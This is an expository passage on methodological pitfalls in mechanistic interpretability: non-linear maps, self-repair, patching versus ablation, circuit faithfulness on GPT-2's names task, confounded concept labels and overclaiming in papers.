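Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must give different activations, and each possible output must have some activation that produces it. In the names task, a powerful enough map could do the task for the network by identifying the prompt from the activations, working out which name is repeated, and then choosing activations that make the network output whichever name the causal model requires.

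Their experiments confirm that this is a practical problem. In language models with random weights, they found maps for the names task that made the patched output match the causal model 100% of the time. They also found maps for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Restricting maps to linear ones avoids this result, but researchers may then miss features that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. But they found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so it would be useful to report how much better the same kind of map does on a trained network than on a random one.

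A linear map isn't enough to guarantee a good explanation either. Every dormant pathway and inflated effect described above used a straight direction.

### What each check can exclude

| Check | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the intervention on new prompt sets | A direction that works only on prompts like those used to find it | A dormant pathway that responds in the same way on every prompt |
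| Remove the part of the direction that later layers don't read | An effect that relies on differences the network ignores | A misleading result where researchers don't know what later layers read |
| Compare with whole-state patching | Crediting the network with an effect that the training objective added | A wrong direction whose effect is the right size |
| Freeze attention | An effect that needs a change in attention | An excess that reaches the output another way |
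| Measure the distance from natural states | A patched state unlike any natural one | A small departure that activates a hidden pathway |
| Try the same kind of map on a random network | A fit that comes entirely from the map | An inflated effect in the trained network |
| Trace what writes to the direction and what reads it | A direction that is inactive in normal operation | Other natural routes to the same output |

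Tracing gives the most direct evidence about normal operation, but it requires the most prior knowledge. Makelov and colleagues could trace the residual-stream direction because Wang and colleagues had already identified the main heads in the circuit. The heads that signal the position of the repeated name write to this direction. It is also similar to the direction that most affects the attention of the heads that copy the answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

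## When is a stable effect real but the explanation wrong?

The misleading effects in the last section came from states the network doesn't reach by itself. An explanation can also be wrong when the researcher sets a component to an ordinary value and the network does use that component. The effect is then real and may be the same in every prompt set, but the researcher misunderstands what the component does or how much depends on it.

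### Two components that carry the same thing

Suppose a network's output is

Y = 2·max(h1, h4),

where h1 and h4 both equal u, and max takes the larger of the two. The output is 2 when u is 1 and 0 when u is 0. The table shows how much each intervention changes it.

| Intervention | Inputs with u = 0 | Inputs with u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate h1 (set it to 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch h1 to 1 | +2 | 0 |
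| Ablate h1 and h4 together | 0 | −2 |

Ablating h1 alone has no effect on any input, so a researcher who runs only that test may conclude that the output doesn't depend on h1. If the researcher instead only patches h1 from 0 to 1 on inputs with u = 0, the output rises by 2 every time, which may suggest that it depends on h1 alone. Both results hold in any prompt set, but both conclusions are wrong because either activation is enough to produce the output. Ablating the two together would show this.

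A full test of interventional invariance would show that the effect differs between prompt sets A and B. It compares h1 = 1 with h1 = 0 on every input, so the average effect is twice the share of inputs with u = 0. That gives 1 in set A and 0.4 in set B. But many studies intervene in only one direction, and then the difference doesn't show.

### Self-repair in language models

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla model compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which they named the "Hydra effect". Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the attention layer's own contribution explained 92% of the variance in the amount of compensation. However, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

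Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small has backup heads because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The effect also appeared in DeepMind's model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and compared the drop in the correct word's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

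Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of the repair, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. The effect of ablating a head can therefore vary between prompts even if the head contributes the same amount to each.

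In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible, again using the names task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect with and without the three main heads in place, then rank heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the toy network, this would find h4, because ablating it does nothing while h1 is intact but lowers the output once h1 is gone. In GPT-2 small, the ranking identified the backup heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three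 heads that did similar damage, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.40. The method is only a partial solution, because the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

### Do backups really switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in when another fails were usually at work already, so it is a mistake to describe them as "backup" components that wait for a failure. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

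An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the main neurons' values in small steps, from normal, through a neutral midpoint, to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured how much other directions contributed to the answer. The contribution of a backup with a threshold would stay flat and then jump, but most contributions changed linearly. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these gave more support to the right answer as the main neurons' signal weakened. The clearest examples push against the right answer in the intact model, and ablating the main neurons weakens that push.

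This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the results at two intermediate steps fairly well. But a straight line doesn't show that every backup is a counterweight. In the toy network, when u is 1 and a researcher lowers h1 gradually, the contribution of h4 is 2·(1 − h1), which is also a straight line. The two cases differ in the intact network, where h4 adds nothing to what h1 provides, while a counterweight lowers the score.

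Ahmad and colleagues also chose their directions by the words each one promotes or suppresses, so the proportion of counterweights among other components may be different. In the GPT-2 names circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the same pattern.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different answers even when no component responds to the loss of another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component adds a separate amount to the output score:

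- Patching a component changes the score by its contribution on the other input minus its contribution on this one.
- Ablating a component changes the score by minus its contribution on this input.

We cannot infer the size of a component's ablation effect from the size of its patching effect, or vice versa. For example, a component that adds 3 to the score on every input has no patching effect, but ablating it always lowers the score by 3.

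Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one component changes the network's answer but ablating any one component does not. In its simplest form, two components each contribute −0.5 on one input and 1 on another, so the totals are −1 and 2, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Patching either component from the second input into the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either component on the first input gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who only patched would think that each component controls the answer, while one who only ablated would think that neither matters.

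Part of this disagreement comes from counting only flipped answers, since the ablation still moves the score from −1 to −0.5. Reporting the score wouldn't help with the max network, where ablating h1 doesn't change the output. The theorem doesn't apply to that network either, because its components' effects don't add separately. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) covers this more general case and shows that a component's patching effect includes its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 names circuit, patching can therefore miss or exaggerate a component's importance when it depends on other components.

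### A stable circuit with the wrong description

A circuit can also perform well on new prompts for a reason that has nothing to do with its published explanation. Wang and colleagues described the names circuit in GPT-2 small as a three-step procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tests it on prompts where this procedure should fail:

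- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- DoubleIO: the same, with "Mary was happy" added before John gives the drink
- TripleIO: the same as DoubleIO, with "Mary sat on a bench" added as well.

"Mary" is still the right answer, but both names appear more than once, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. Discarding the most frequent name would give "John" on the TripleIO prompts. The table shows the average logit difference between the right and wrong names on 200 prompts of each kind.

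| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's score falls by almost two-thirds, while the circuit's score barely changes and its answers are almost always right. The circuit therefore no longer behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. Someone who looked only at the circuit would mistakenly think that the explanation had passed a hard test.

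The cause is that researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values, including connections that mattered little on the original prompts. In the names circuit, the heads that detect repetition keep their input from the second "John" but lose their input from the second "Mary", so they can mark only "John" as repeated. Later heads then suppress "John" and output "Mary". The paper calls this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John.

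The full model works differently. On the DoubleIO prompts, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit. The original prompts can't reveal this difference because they repeat only "John".

The list of components held up much better than the description of what they do. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% of the connections shared on DoubleIO and 85% on TripleIO. They take this as a sign that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair if the claim is that these heads help to choose the name, but not if it is that they carry out the three-step procedure. Comparing the circuit with the full model on every prompt set, instead of only checking whether the circuit gets the right answer,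 would expose this kind of error.

### Damage that affects every task

If a component is necessary for everything a model does, ablating it will lower the score on any task. A researcher who tests only one task may take the drop as evidence about how the model does that task. The effect will probably also be very stable, because the component matters for every prompt.

One common control is to ablate random components of the same number and type, as Zhao and colleagues did with neurons. This shows whether the chosen components matter more than others. To find out whether they matter to this task in particular, the researcher also has to measure the damage to unrelated tasks. Suppose ablating a circuit for the names task lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, while ablating a matched random set lowers it by 5. If ablating the same circuit also lowers accuracy on addition problems by 40 points,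 the difference from the random set is not evidence that the circuit is specific to the names task.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both controls on five language models. Their six tasks included addition, logic, the names task and exam questions. They built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Then they calculated a specificity gap:

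accuracy lost on a task when they ablated its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it when they ablated the other tasks' circuits.

For circuits made of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Yet for most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a matched random set. The two results are compatible because the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feedforward blocks. The random sets came from outside the circuit, so they were unlikely to contain these important shared blocks.

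Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their task than circuits made of larger components, but they changed much more from prompt to prompt. For a typical model and task, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. The most consistent circuits were therefore also the least specific to their task, which counts against treating consistency as a sign of a good explanation.

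The result doesn't show that models lack mechanisms for particular tasks, because a feedforward block contains thousands of neurons, and ablating all of them can disable specialised and general mechanisms at once. The gap could also be small because accuracy can't fall below zero. If two ablations both ruin the model's performance, accuracy can't show which did more damage.

Patching can help to separate components that affect which answer the model gives from those that merely keep it running. If a component makes the same contribution to two prompts, patching it from one to the other changes nothing, even if the model would do badly without it. A researcher who patches between two prompts from the names task that have different answers is therefore less likely to pick up components of the second kind.

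### A real effect with the wrong name

Even a specific effect can support a wrong explanation if two concepts always occur together in the prompts. Suppose every harmful request in a researcher's prompts mentions a weapon, and no harmless request does. The researcher finds an activation that is 1 on the harmful requests and 0 on the harmless ones. Setting it to 1 makes the model refuse, so the researcher names it "harmfulness". But it could just as well represent the mention of a weapon.

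| Request | Activation if it represents harm | Activation if it represents a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a knife attack | 1 | 1 |
| Help with tax fraud | 1 | 0 |
| Where to see medieval swords | 0 | 1 |
| A recipe for bread | 0 | 0 |

The researcher's prompts are all like those in the first and last rows, where the two names fit equally well. Requests about tax fraud and medieval swords would distinguish between the names.

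However, repeating the same intervention on the new requests might not reveal the mistake. Setting the activation to 1 could make the model refuse to discuss swords and bread alike, whichever name is correct, because the intervention only tests how the activation affects the output. The name is a claim about which inputs turn the activation on, so to check it, the researcher should record the activation's normal value on the new requests.

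Joshi and colleagues regard this as a general limit on what researchers can learn from their data. In their example, the sentiment and topic of reviews always change together. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to find the difference. More prompts of the same kind would not help, just as weighing the filings again would not.

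This problem affects steering too. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that reliably shifts behaviour a "control handle", and argue that its success doesn't show that the model represents the concept the vector is named after. The vector might combine several concepts, as plausibly happened with Tan and colleagues' vectors that partly favoured a particular answer letter.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

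Researchers often test a circuit by checking whether it can reproduce the model's behaviour without the other components. In the max network, h1 passes this test because the output is still 2·u when h4 is 0. But h4 also passes when h1 is 0. Both results hold in every prompt set, so stability can't justify calling either h1 or h4 "the" circuit.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three claims that people tend to confuse: that a component is sufficient to change the output, that it is necessary for the output, and that it is the only component that can do the job. A successful patch supports only the claim of sufficiency. A useful test of the third claim is to remove the proposed circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task. If it can, another circuit must exist. If it can't, there may still be another circuit, since two circuits might share a component that both need.

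Different search methods often return different circuits. Li and Subramani compared two methods that estimate the effect of patching each component. On average, the circuits they found for the same task had an overlap (Jaccard index) of only 0.23. One of the methods found circuits for different tasks that had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. Either method could have missed important components or included useless ones, so we can't conclude that both found a complete mechanism. But a researcher who used only one of them would not have known that the other gives a different answer.

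### How often do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues' survey of 186 claims gives a rough answer. They used Pearl's levels to compare the kind of causal question each method could answer with the kind the claim's wording seemed to answer. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. The rate was highest in papers about finding circuits (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%). It was no higher in abstracts than elsewhere.

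These figures come with several caveats, most of which Joshi and colleagues point out themselves:

- One language model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the claims, and the seven models that rated them agreed only moderately on the gaps.
- The researchers arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers, and 16% of these needed corrections, mainly to where the claim appeared.
- The scoring ignored hedges. A paper that says "the circuit" in its abstract and admits later that there may be others gets the same score as one that never admits it.
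- If we treat phrases like "the circuit" as mere convention, the rate falls to 47%.

Joshi and colleagues say that the survey measures how readers might interpret the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. We can't use it to determine how many of the explanations are wrong.

A position paper from May 2026 makes a more specific complaint. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers report what changed when they intervened without explaining why the change singles out their proposed mechanism. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for the evidence to do this. For a circuit found by patching, one such assumption is that the circuit includes every route that matters. Another is that patching doesn't activate a different route. Lin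 and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a separate section, with reasons to believe them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

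Their main audit covered ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random and all coded by one person. None had a separate section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five supported a causal claim with a measure such as a circuit's faithfulness to the full model without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so to some extent.

A second audit, in which two coders checked 30 papers, again reported that none had a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the body of a paper has such a section, so this result adds little to the first audit. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as a partial statement of assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a measure of success in place of an argument about assumptions, depending on how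 Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

The proposal is sensible even if the audits are weak. Someone who had to write "the circuit includes every route that matters" would have good reason to look for prompts on which missing routes matter, such as the DoubleIO prompts. But authors can list only the assumptions they have thought of. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have real content.

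### Is a reliable handle enough?

Some researchers think interpretability should aim for useful results and worry less about finding the true mechanism. Lin and Liu do not object, as long as such papers avoid causal language. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, who proposed in 2025 that researchers choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. If a steering vector makes a model refuse whenever its operators want it to, the operators may not need to know whether the vector represents harm or weapons.

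Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is valuable only if it carries over to the real goal. Several explanations may fit the test results equally well but make different predictions about new situations. Without knowing which is right, we can't say when the method will stop working.

The pragmatic view is reasonable when people have tested an intervention under the conditions in which they will use it. It is riskier when they rely on the explanation to predict what a different intervention will do. In the max network, setting h1 to 1 always turns the output on. But someone who concluded that the output depends on h1 alone would also expect setting h1 to 0 to turn it off, which never works while h4 is 1. Similarly, operators who can make a model refuse a dangerous request may not have made it unable to help with one.

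Researchers could discover the problem by testing the off switch, even without a better explanation, but they would need to test every new use the same way. For example, the activation that represents weapons could reliably make a model refuse and still be a poor detector of harmful requests, because it would stay low when someone asked for help with tax fraud.
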